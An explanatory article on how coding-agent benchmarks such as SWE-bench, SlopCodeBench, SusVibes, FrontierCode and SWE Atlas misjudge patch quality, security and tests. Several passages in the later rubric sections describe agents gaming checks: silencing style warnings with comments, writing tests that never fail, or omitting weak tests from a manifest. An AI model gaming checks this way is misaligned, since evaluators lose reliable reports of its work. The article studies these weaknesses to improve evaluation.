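- Claude Opus 4 barely improved on the merge rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, only for maintainers to reject them for code quality.
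- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, noted in LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The pass-to-pass tests check for such breakage, so they may be working as intended. Ritter also thinks judgments of code quality are partly personal opinion.

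Maintainers rejected some passing patches over core functionality, so part of the gap is about correctness. That part is probably less than half, since METR's maintainers rejected about 60% of passing patches, while Wang and colleagues' estimates of the share that were wrong ranged from 11% to 31%. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different agents.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

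| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon according to tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The exact minutes are not very reliable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. The maintainers' column also seems to use raw decisions. If so, its horizons are short partly because the reviewers were strict, accepting only 68% of even the human patches. METR considers the large difference between the columns robust, but not the trend in either.

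### Limits of the comparison

The agents had one attempt and received no feedback. Human contributors normally revise a patch after review, and the reference patches had been through that process, so METR was comparing first drafts by models with finished work by people. METR says its results don't show a limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. A rejection also matters little if the agent can fix the problem in a minute, for example by renaming a function when a maintainer asks.

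The maintainers also worked without continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that a project runs on every proposed change. METR couldn't run these on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. It is unclear which way this biased the decisions, because a maintainer without CI might miss a formatting error that the checks would have caught, or might reject a patch out of caution. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which clearly favoured the agents. In the August 2025 study, all four passing patches had too few tests, so ordinary review would probably have been harsher.

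By contrast, METR may have exaggerated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests. Correcting for that rate changes little. But a sample this small is compatible with a rate as high as 19%, and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random. A 19% rate would raise the average raw merge rate by about eight points and still leave a raw gap of about 27 points. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, so a rate well above 3.7% is believable.

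The gap appears in all three projects. After normalisation it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's. Maintainers don't seem to have become stricter after seeing the same issue several times. METR tested for this with a regression on 329 patches, but its 265 passing AI patches and 47 reference patches total only 312, and METR doesn't explain the difference.

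METR's claim about progress over time is much weaker. Across all five models, the normalised merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in trend fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. Without GPT-5, the gap between test score and merge rate was still 20.6 points. The study therefore provides good evidence that test scores overstated mergeability for these models, but almost no evidence about whether the problem was getting worse.

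### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out that much of the enthusiasm for AI coding at the time was about later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. No one appears to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026, and METR's list of shorter research updates, *Notes*, included no follow-up as of November 2026.

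Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, argued that even a tenfold gap closes quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was roughly seven times as long when judged by tests as when judged by maintainers. At Becker's rate, the horizon judged by maintainers would take between 8 and 17 months (2.8 doublings) to reach the level that the horizon judged by tests had already reached in 2025. Test scores would also have risen by then, so the gap might be as large as before.

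The nearest evidence on later models comes from ordinary software projects. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) follows developers who switched to a newer model. It covers six upgrades, each to a model whose SWE-Bench Pro score was between 5 and 18 points above its predecessor's. Merge rates fell slightly after five of the upgrades, and no change was statistically significant. Developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). However, whichever model developers used, more than 90% of pull requests were merged within a week and over 70% within an hour. A better model could hardly raise the one-week rate, and a merge within an hour may not involve much review. Developers may also give a better model harder work.

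Other field data have similar problems. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, but only 43% of those by Copilot. According to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on 717 manually inspected pull requests, such outcomes depend on each project's way of working as well as the agent's ability. Reviewers sometimes guide the agent to a better version or add their own changes before merging, and some rejections have nothing to do with the code. The 71% therefore doesn't show that maintainers are more lenient in practice than in METR's study.

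The things METR's reviewers criticised show some signs of improvement. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) reports critical flaws in 10.3% of sampled tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models wrote for the project Quay, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.6 and later. METR had offered the August 2025 results as a partial explanation for its finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. But in February 2026 it judged that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than before, although it called its new data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026). Neither finding includes a merge rate.

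Cognition's FrontierCode applies maintainers' standards to models from 2026. According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, spent over 40 hours on each, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. But FrontierCode grades patches with tests and a rubric written in advance, so its scores don't show how often a maintainer who read the patches blind would accept them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

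### Relying on one maintainer's judgment

If one maintainer's decision is the standard, the human-written reference patches score 68%. A model that wrote equally good patches would also score 68%, and a reader who took 100% as the target would wrongly conclude that it failed about a third of its tasks.

METR's figure doesn't show why the maintainers rejected the other 32%. The person reviewing a patch may not have been the one who merged it, project standards may have risen since, and the lack of CI may have mattered. METR randomly split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, but only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study can't show how often two would have disagreed.

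Reviewers sometimes disagree about the same patch. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch for Qt, a toolkit for building applications. One reviewer approved it, and another blocked it because its scope was too narrow. They discussed the scope for five days and never agreed. They wanted different things from the patch, so reading it more carefully would not have settled the disagreement.

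One maintainer's rejection of a single patch is fairly weak evidence. If half of 100 patches are mergeable, and a maintainer accepts 68% of those and 10% of the rest, the maintainer rejects 16 mergeable patches and 45 unmergeable ones. About a quarter of the rejected patches are therefore mergeable. A majority vote of three such maintainers would accept 76% of the mergeable patches instead of 68%, but only if their mistakes were independent. If all three apply a rule that the project introduced after the original merge, they will reject the same patches and the vote won't help.

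Comparisons between models suffer less from this. If the same maintainers review two models' patches for the same tasks, without knowing which model wrote each patch, their strictness affects both scores. With enough patches, much of the random variation averages out. A shared preference can still favour one model, for instance if the maintainers dislike long comments and one model writes more of them.

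A benchmark that rejects individual patches for poor quality therefore needs several reviewers, or criteria that a project's maintainers have agreed on in advance. Its developers can test either approach on the reference patches before they grade any model. If many of the project's merged patches fail a criterion, the developers should find out why before using it to reject a model's patches.

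## Duplication, complexity and decay that tests do not register

A one-shot test suite measures a program in its current state, so it can't show how much work the next change will take. Suppose two agents each write a program that searches Python files, and both programs pass every test. One agent scatters Python-specific details through every function, while the other keeps them in one place. The difference matters only when someone asks for JavaScript support, and by then the benchmark has given both programs the same score. A maintainer who reads the patches may foresee the trouble, but has to guess which changes people will want.

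The amount of code a model writes also seems to have little bearing on its pass rate. In a comparison of coding models by the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote the longest changes, at 1.65 times the median for a task. Neither the length of the changes nor any other habit examined predicted how often a model solved its tasks.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard it is to change code later by having agents make the changes. It has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation, so it has to work out its own design from the code.

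In one problem, the agent builds a code-search program like the one above. The first version finds exact text and regular-expression matches in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by the structure of the code, the fourth makes automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests. It therefore chooses all the functions and files itself, whereas in SWE-bench it works inside a structure that people designed.

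Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates. A checkpoint is strictly solved if the program passes all its tests, including those from every earlier checkpoint, so one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later checkpoint a strict failure. A checkpoint is solved in isolation if the program passes the tests for the new specification, and core-solved if the program passes the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly.

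### Computing verbosity and erosion

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns and counted the lines that match a rule or belong to a structural copy of other code:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{clone lines}|}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

An agent adding JavaScript to the search program might write this:

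```python
def python_files(paths):
    found = []
    for i in range(len(paths)):
        if paths[i].endswith(".py"):
            found.append(paths[i])
    return found

def javascript_files(paths):
    found = []
    for i in range(len(paths)):
        if paths[i].endswith(".js"):
            found.append(paths[i])
    return found
```

The functions differ only in their names and the file ending, so all 12 lines are clones. The `range(len(paths))` loops also match a rule, but each line counts only once. If the program has 40 lines and the rest are clean, its verbosity is 12/40, or 0.30. A single function that takes the file ending as an argument would remove the clones, and looping over `paths` directly would remove the flagged lines.

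Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which starts at 1 for each function and rises by 1 for each branch or loop. Every function $f$ gets a mass that depends on its complexity and its number of source lines (SLOC):

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Here is an invented program with three functions:

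| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| `load_rules` | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| `main` | 3 | 16 | 12 |

Only `search` is above the cutoff, so erosion is 128/160, or 0.80. Suppose the next feature needs four more branches and 36 more lines. If the agent puts them into `search`, that function's mass rises to 20 × √100 = 200, and erosion rises to 200/232, or 0.86. If it writes a new function instead, the new function has a mass of 5 × √36 = 30, and erosion falls to 128/190, or 0.67. Both versions could pass the same tests.

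The cutoff can make the measure change abruptly. Splitting the original `search` into two functions with complexities of 8 and 9 would lower erosion from 0.80 to zero, although the program would make as many decisions as before.

### How the code changed

Of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, GPT 5.5 had the highest strict solve rate, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). It solved 55 checkpoints in isolation, so at 26 of those the new feature worked but something from an earlier checkpoint didn't. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. Newer models have done only slightly better. GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict rate, 16.33% (32 checkpoints), on the November 2026 leaderboard in *SlopCode Bench* by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark.

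Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (each one agent's run through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. Some increase in that number was expected as the programs grew, but erosion is a share, so it doesn't rise just because there is more code.

For example, in Claude Opus 4.7's solution to forge, a problem about building a command-line resource manager, the `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first used Python's standard parser for command-line options. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced the parser with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with its own nearly identical pair of branches.

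Duplication also accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. It grew by 96% over the trajectories, while the density of lines that matched a rule grew by only 0.3%.

The core pass rate also fell, from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. But later specifications may be harder, and a longer program costs more to read however well it is written. Separating these effects from those of poor code would require starting some agents at a late checkpoint with clean code, and the main experiment includes no such runs.

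### Comparison with human-maintained repositories

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two measures to 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the repositories' (0.44 against 0.19) and twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). Only 18 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Erosion varied little with popularity. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33, and projects with over 10,000 averaged 0.37.

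The human repositories also got worse over time. Among those with enough history to compare, erosion rose in 53% and verbosity in 68%, which isn't far below the agents' 75.5%. Erosion rose faster in the agents' code, by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint against a median of 0.5 per sampled commit in the repositories. These rates are hard to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may fix one line in a huge one. A hundred bad lines that would noticeably raise the erosion of a small program would barely change that of a large repository. The difference in levels between agent and human code is therefore more informative than the difference in speed.

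The levels in human and agent code are not directly comparable either. The rules for wasteful code came partly from patterns that people had complained about, so they may over-represent patterns typical of AI code. The human repositories also include frameworks and scientific libraries, whereas the agents wrote small tools and web services. Human programmers building the same 36 programs under the same changing specifications would be a better control.

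On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort setting scores 0.158 for verbosity, below the human average, but 0.559 for erosion, well above the human average. Snorkel AI counts 205 distinct rules for verbosity and the paper counts 137, so the verbosity scores may not be comparable. If they are, newer models may have largely stopped writing redundant lines while still concentrating logic in a few large functions.

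### What instructions can change

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether asking for better code helps. Their "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, long if/else chains, single-use variables and other bad habits. The table compares this prompt with a plain instruction to solve the task.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
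|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The anti-slop prompt made the code cleaner from the start, but the code generally still decayed. A second prompt, which asked agents to plan first and refactor at the end, helped less and didn't stop the decay either. Across the prompts, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with.

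Lowering the starting level still helps considerably. If erosion rises by 1.3 points per checkpoint, undoing the reductions in the table would take 17 to 22 more checkpoints, and the longest problem has only eight.

It is less clear that the code became easier to change. The prompt lists much of what the two measures count, so the scores would probably fall even if the agents had only learned what to avoid. Kadam got a different result on other tasks, where models had a single call. Quality instructions increased the number of maintainability issues that automated analysers reported for every model, and barely changed complexity. The effect of such instructions seems to depend heavily on their wording and on how quality is measured.

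### Whether the measures predict maintenance cost

Verbosity and erosion are proxies, and a project can have good reasons for a high score. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This repeats a lot of code but lets developers change one model without breaking another. Scikit-learn, a mature library whose maintainers took part in METR's review, has a very low verbosity of 0.094 but an above-average erosion of 0.407.

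Orlanski and colleagues tested whether erosion at one checkpoint predicts the pass rate and cost of the next. Its correlation with pass rate was −0.018, which is practically zero, and its correlation with cost was 0.167. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to length left these results much the same. The number of lines of code was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Part of that advantage may come from timing, because programs are longest at late checkpoints, when the specifications may also be hardest.

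The prompt experiment is a more direct test because it changed code quality but kept the tasks the same. If eroded code were expensive to extend within a few checkpoints, the cleaner code should have been cheaper to extend or more often correct. Instead, cost rose for all three models, and no model's strict solve rate improved. The extra cost may have come from tidying up, which would hide any savings. But the leaderboard shows the same pattern for Claude Opus 5.5. A higher effort setting cut erosion from 0.700 to 0.495, quadrupled the cost and slightly lowered the strict solve rate.

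Eight checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to make later changes much harder, and an agent that can read a 240-line function in seconds may be less hindered by it than a person would be. Orlanski and colleagues cite earlier software research that links this kind of decay to slower changes and higher maintenance costs. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up considerably at first, but the gain faded, while the increases in complexity and analyser warnings persisted. This is consistent with complexity slowing later work, though the gain could also have faded for other reasons.

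There is good evidence that agents' code becomes more complex and repetitive as they extend it, but only weak evidence that complexity and repetition scores predict how much work the next change will take. Neither score alone is a good enough reason to reject a patch.

### Working code that an attacker can exploit

Security is easier to check than maintainability because a tester can demonstrate a vulnerability by running the code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, the security benchmark that Kadam also used. It is based on 186 features that human developers first wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature from its codebase and asked agents to implement it from a description that did not mention the security risk. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked for the vulnerability.

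The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

One task involved Django's password-checking function. For accounts with no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version returned immediately. Both versions correctly reject the login, so the functional tests pass. But with the agent's version, an attacker can time the responses and learn that an account exists, because a username that doesn't exist gets a slower reply. The insecure version is also faster, so a benchmark that rewarded speed would score it higher.

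The 79.3% figure shows that functional tests are a very poor check on security in places where mistakes are likely. It doesn't apply to ordinary programming tasks, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a person had already got wrong. The original human version of every feature passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, so the result can't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

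The agents already had a general reminder to consider security. Telling them exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and lowered the share of working solutions from 57.0% to 55.4%. Asking the agent to identify the risks itself had a similar security benefit but lowered the share of working solutions by seven points.

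Newer models haven't closed the gap between working code and secure code. Endor Labs, a security vendor that runs a leaderboard based on SusVibes, reports in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for function and 17.3% for security. Kadam's figure for current agents, four in ten, is only slightly below the 45% of tasks on which Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working but insecure code in 2025.

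## How individual rubric criteria are checked

A rubric can include qualities that a project's tests leave out, such as readable code or a change of reasonable size. But each criterion needs its own verifier, which, like a test suite, can pass bad work or fail good work. Cognition's FrontierCode, released in June 2026, combines six kinds of check, each of which reduces some errors and introduces others.

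### FrontierCode's tasks and checks

Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the benchmark's 150 tasks. According to Lu and colleagues, the tasks were chosen by hand from freeform requests and series of related pull requests, whereas earlier benchmarks scraped single pull requests automatically. The agent gets the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style, and a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. It has to work out the maintainer's other wishes from the codebase, as a human contributor would.

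In one task from jsonschema, a C++ project, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that always prints to standard error (the output channel for problems) and adds the prefix `warning:`. It then has to use this function for every warning in the codebase.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, whose failure rejects the solution, or as a non-blocker, which only changes the score. The table shows the six checks. A diff is the list of lines that a patch adds and removes.

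| Check | Input | Procedure | Passes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | Patched codebase, hidden test files | Add the files, run them, remove them | All the tests pass |
| Command | Patched codebase, a shell command | Run the command, for example a build or a style check | The exit code is 0 |
| Agent's own tests | The agent's tests, the unfixed codebase | Run the tests on the old code | The tests fail |
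| Adapted tests | Patched codebase, reference tests | A language model fits the tests or the application code to the agent's implementation, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope | The diff | Compare the changed files and the size of the diff with set limits; a language model may also judge where the changes fall | The diff is within the limits |
| LLM judge | The diff, a written instruction | A language model scores the diff | The score reaches a threshold |

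### Hidden tests and shell commands

Injected tests work much like the tests in SWE-bench. They reject patches that don't solve the problem, but they can fail to cover an input or depend on one implementation.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the announcement of the October version, puts more weight on criteria for what it calls thoroughness. These cover requirements that the prompt doesn't state but an agent could infer from the prompt and the code. For example, the prompt may report a bug in one code path when a similar path has the same bug, and a solution has to fix both. Such a criterion rejects superficial repairs that would otherwise pass.

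The criterion could also recreate the fault in SWE-bench's `nthroot_mod` task, whose tests covered more than the description. Here, unlike in that task, the agent is supposed to be able to find the second bug by reading the code. Whoever wrote the criterion will find it hard to judge whether the agent reasonably could, because they already know where the bug is.

Commands check that a patch builds and follows the project's mechanical rules. Each command returns an exit code when it finishes, a number that is conventionally 0 for success. These checks would have caught many of the formatting and linting errors that METR found in patches that passed their tests. They take little compute and give the same result every time, as long as the software they depend on stays the same.

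However, a command can return an exit code of 0 even when the patch breaks the rule being checked. In jsonschema, the build command also formats the code, so it may correct a badly formatted patch and still return 0. Under the guidelines, the agent should therefore run `make` and confirm that no changes remain. A criterion would need a second command that fails if the first one altered any files. An agent can also silence a style warning with a special comment instead of fixing the code. Conversely, a command that already fails on the old codebase will reject every patch, though running it on the reference patch should reveal that.

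### Tests that a language model adapts

Some hidden tests depend on a particular name, such as `get_annotation` in the pylint task. One remedy is to tell the agent which names to use. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts add a requirements brief and an optional interface to each problem. These additions make the prompt longer and settle decisions that a contributor would normally make alone.

FrontierCode keeps its prompts short and adapts the tests instead. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests or the application code until they fit the agent's implementation. The tests then run as usual.

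Adaptation reduces false negatives, but the model may also repair a real fault. Suppose the hidden tests call `find_user` and expect `None` for an unknown user. The agent has named its function `get_user`, and it raises a `KeyError` if the user doesn't exist. The model could connect the two in either of these ways:

```python
# Changes only the name
def find_user(user_id):
    return get_user(user_id)

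# Also changes the behaviour
def find_user(user_id):
    try:
        return get_user(user_id)
    except KeyError:
        return None
```

The test exposes the error with the first version, but the patch passes with the second. If the task description specifies that unknown users should return `None`, the second version misses a bug. If the description doesn't mention them, raising an error is a legitimate design and the second version is fairer. The model therefore has to decide which differences matter, which is much of what the test was supposed to determine.

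Editing the tests has a similar risk, since a model that updates an expected error message might also loosen the assertion around it. Lu and colleagues emphasise that the tests are deterministic once edited, but the model could edit them differently on another run. An evaluator can reduce both problems by saving the edits and confirming that the adapted tests still fail on code with a known fault.

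### Limits on where and how much a patch changes

The scope check can allow or forbid changes to particular files, or require the agent to delete a file. It can also limit the number of changed lines and files, and the net growth of the code. A language model can check that a change stays within one function. These limits reduce the chance of accepting a patch with unrelated edits, which a test suite doesn't detect unless they break something.

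Limits on changed lines and files can reject good engineering. Replacing two duplicate six-line functions with one may change up to 18 lines, not counting the calls to them, but makes the program six lines shorter. A strict limit on changed lines would penalise that cleanup, unlike a limit on net growth. File limits can likewise penalise the best solution if it moves a helper function somewhere the rubric's author didn't expect. An agent that knew about a size limit might also leave out tests to save lines.

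### Style and design

Some criteria concern code that behaves the same whether or not it meets them. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, some warnings have several lines, and one blocker requires the agent to send the whole message through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream.

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so testing the output cannot distinguish them. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each message would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. Rejecting this patch is a false negative if the standard is correctness, but it is right if the standard is mergeability and the maintainer would refuse the patch rather than ask for a quick correction. The task description is also ambiguous, because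 it asks for the function wherever the code prints `warning: <message>`, and the later lines have no such prefix.

FrontierCode uses an LLM judge for qualities such as idiomatic code and readability. The judge can detect problems that are hard to express as tests, so it reduces false positives. It also adds its own errors and biases, and someone has to choose the threshold.

SWE Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, gives the judge less discretion. The judge answers only yes or no for each criterion. Under the published grading prompt (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026, *SWE Atlas*), the judge must not consider whether the requirement is desirable and must treat examples after "such as" as optional. If a criterion asks for a helper to move into a shared package "such as" a certain folder, another shared folder is acceptable. This should prevent some false negatives, but it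 puts more responsibility on whoever words the criterion.

### Checking the agent's own tests

METR's staff found too few tests in all four passing patches they reviewed in 2025. FrontierCode checks an agent's tests by running them on the codebase as it was before the fix, which Cognition calls a reverse-classical check. If the tests pass there, they don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to solve. Counting the tests an agent adds would miss this, because an agent can satisfy a count with tests that never fail.

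In 90 of SWE Atlas's 284 tasks, the agent has to write tests for code that already works. The tests must pass on that code. To check that they can also detect a bug, the evaluator replaces the body of the relevant function with a stub that does nothing, returns a fixed value or raises an error. The tests must then fail.

The two checks accept different tests. Suppose an agent writes a single test for `kernS`, the SymPy function that crashed on one input:

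| What the test does | On the unfixed code | With a stub that returns nothing | With a stub that raises an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `kernS` on the crashing input but doesn't check the result | Fails, so accepted | Passes, so rejected | Fails, so accepted |
| Checks the result for the crashing input | Fails, so accepted | Fails, so accepted | Fails, so accepted |
| Checks the result for an input that always worked | Passes, so rejected | Fails, so accepted | Fails, so accepted |

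The first test is weak because it would accept any answer from `kernS`. FrontierCode's check accepts it anyway, and so does a stub that raises an error. The third test could be useful for catching future mistakes, but it can't show that the agent understood this bug.

FrontierCode's check is weaker still when the task is to add a function. If that function is `LOG_WARNING()`, a C++ test that calls it can't compile on the old codebase, so the test fails whatever it checks. A test that always fails would also fail on the old code, so the evaluator needs to run the test on the patched code too, as SWE Atlas does on the working code. Even a test that passes there can be wrong, because an agent that misunderstood the task could write a test that requires the wrong behaviour and a patch that provides it.

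Raghavendra and colleagues give an example of a test that passes with a stub. In a task from paperless-ngx, a document management program, the agent had to test a function that processes email. The stub returned 0 and did nothing else. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the program had already seen, checking that it returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place. The stub also met these conditions, so the test passed with it and the agent failed the check. The reference tests covered actions with visible effects, such as marking an unread message as read.

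The rejection is somewhat harsh, because GPT-5.4's test would still catch a future change that made the program process old messages again. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves criticise agents for rarely testing what a function should not do or should leave unchanged, but an inactive stub tends to pass such tests. An agent can avoid the problem by including both a new message and an old one in the same test, so that the stub fails on the new message.

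Replacing an entire function also creates an unusually obvious fault. A test that detects a missing function may still pass when the function mishandles one boundary case. Raghavendra and colleagues call the check a "coarse necessary signal", and it seems best to treat it that way.

### SWE Atlas's manifest and mandatory criteria

The agent submits a manifest, a file listing every test it added, so that the evaluator knows which tests to run with the stub. An LLM judge compares the manifest with the patch and rejects the submission if the list is inaccurate. Without this check, an agent could keep its weak tests from being run with the stub by leaving them off the list.

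Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the leaderboard page for the test-writing tasks, specifies that every listed test must fail with the stub, so one unrelated test is enough to reject the submission. This discourages agents from adding irrelevant tests, but it also means that harshness towards tests like GPT-5.4's does more harm.

A submission must also meet all the mandatory rubric items. For test writing, these concern only comprehensiveness, meaning whether the tests cover the required cases. In a task about exporting documents, one such item requires a test to check that the program copies a document again if its checksum has changed. Items about where the tests belong, which framework they use and whether they reuse existing helper functions don't affect the result.

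The division between required and optional rubric items sometimes conflicts with the prompt. The export task's prompt includes an explicit instruction to reuse an existing test class, but the matching rubric item is optional, so an agent could ignore the instruction and still pass.

The mandatory items catch some failures that the stub check misses. The models passed the stub check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they met all the mandatory items. The gap was larger, about 15 to 40 points, in the benchmark's 70 refactoring tasks, where ordinary tests check that the program still behaves as before. A refactor that copies code into a new module and leaves the old version behind can pass those tests, so the mandatory items for refactoring cover structure, removal of obsolete code and the absence of harmful changes. Updating the documentation is optional.

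One refactoring task, from the load-testing tool k6, required the agent to replace two methods with one and remove `SetMain`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but kept both old ones. It also failed a hidden test because the new method didn't reuse earlier results, but a more careful version could have passed the tests without removing any of the old code.

### Checking the rubric before using it

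A maintainer can write a reasonable criterion that turns out to reject good solutions or accept bad ones. Lu and colleagues describe three exercises that each FrontierCode author has to complete.

First, the author acts as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, like the `kernS` patch that recognises only one string. If it passes, the rubric has a gap. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat.

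Second, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too strict. But a single alternative can miss this problem. If a rubric rejects a fifth of all valid solutions, one chosen at random would still pass four times out of five. Making the alternative as different as possible from the reference improves the chance of finding the problem, but the author may still not think of the approach that an agent will take.

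The third exercise checks whether the scores distinguish good solutions from mediocre ones. The author writes four solutions meant to score, for example, 0, 30, 70 and 100%. If they score 0, 0, 0 and 100% instead, some of the blockers are probably too strict, or the optional criteria have too little influence. The exercise is better for finding mistakes in the weights than for discovering a quality that the rubric leaves out, because the author knows the criteria while writing the solutions.

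An experienced reviewer then goes through the whole task with its author, and a Cognition researcher makes a final review. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves. SWE Atlas instead has three independent experts audit each task, and its developers remove any rubric item that at least two of the experts consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Independent readers are more likely to notice a requirement that seems natural only to its author, though gaps are more likely to be found by trying to cheat.

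Reviewers also find faults in the original human code. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and one found a security vulnerability. The corrections make the reference solutions more reliable, but they also move the standard away from what the maintainers accepted at the time, which matters for a benchmark that aims to measure mergeability. The share of the original merged changes that pass the rubrics would show how far the standard has moved.

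### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues use the 81% figure for two different claims. They report an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro's, and also 81% fewer misclassification errors, which would include false negatives, than other leading benchmarks.

Datacurve estimates that SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts included 8.5% false positives and 24% false negatives. If both figures are shares of all attempts, reducing only the false positives by 81% would bring them down to 1.6% but leave 25.6% of all verdicts wrong. Reducing all errors by 81% would leave 6.2% wrong. Cognition's baseline may not match Datacurve's, but reducing only the false positives would still leave more errors if there were any false negatives.

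The first claim is also easier to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives, and adding blockers generally makes a benchmark reject more attempts. Lu and colleagues don't say whether their rates are shares of all attempts or only of the wrong ones. If they are shares of all attempts, a hard benchmark has an advantage, because when only 10% of attempts pass, at most 10% can be false positives, however poor the tests are.

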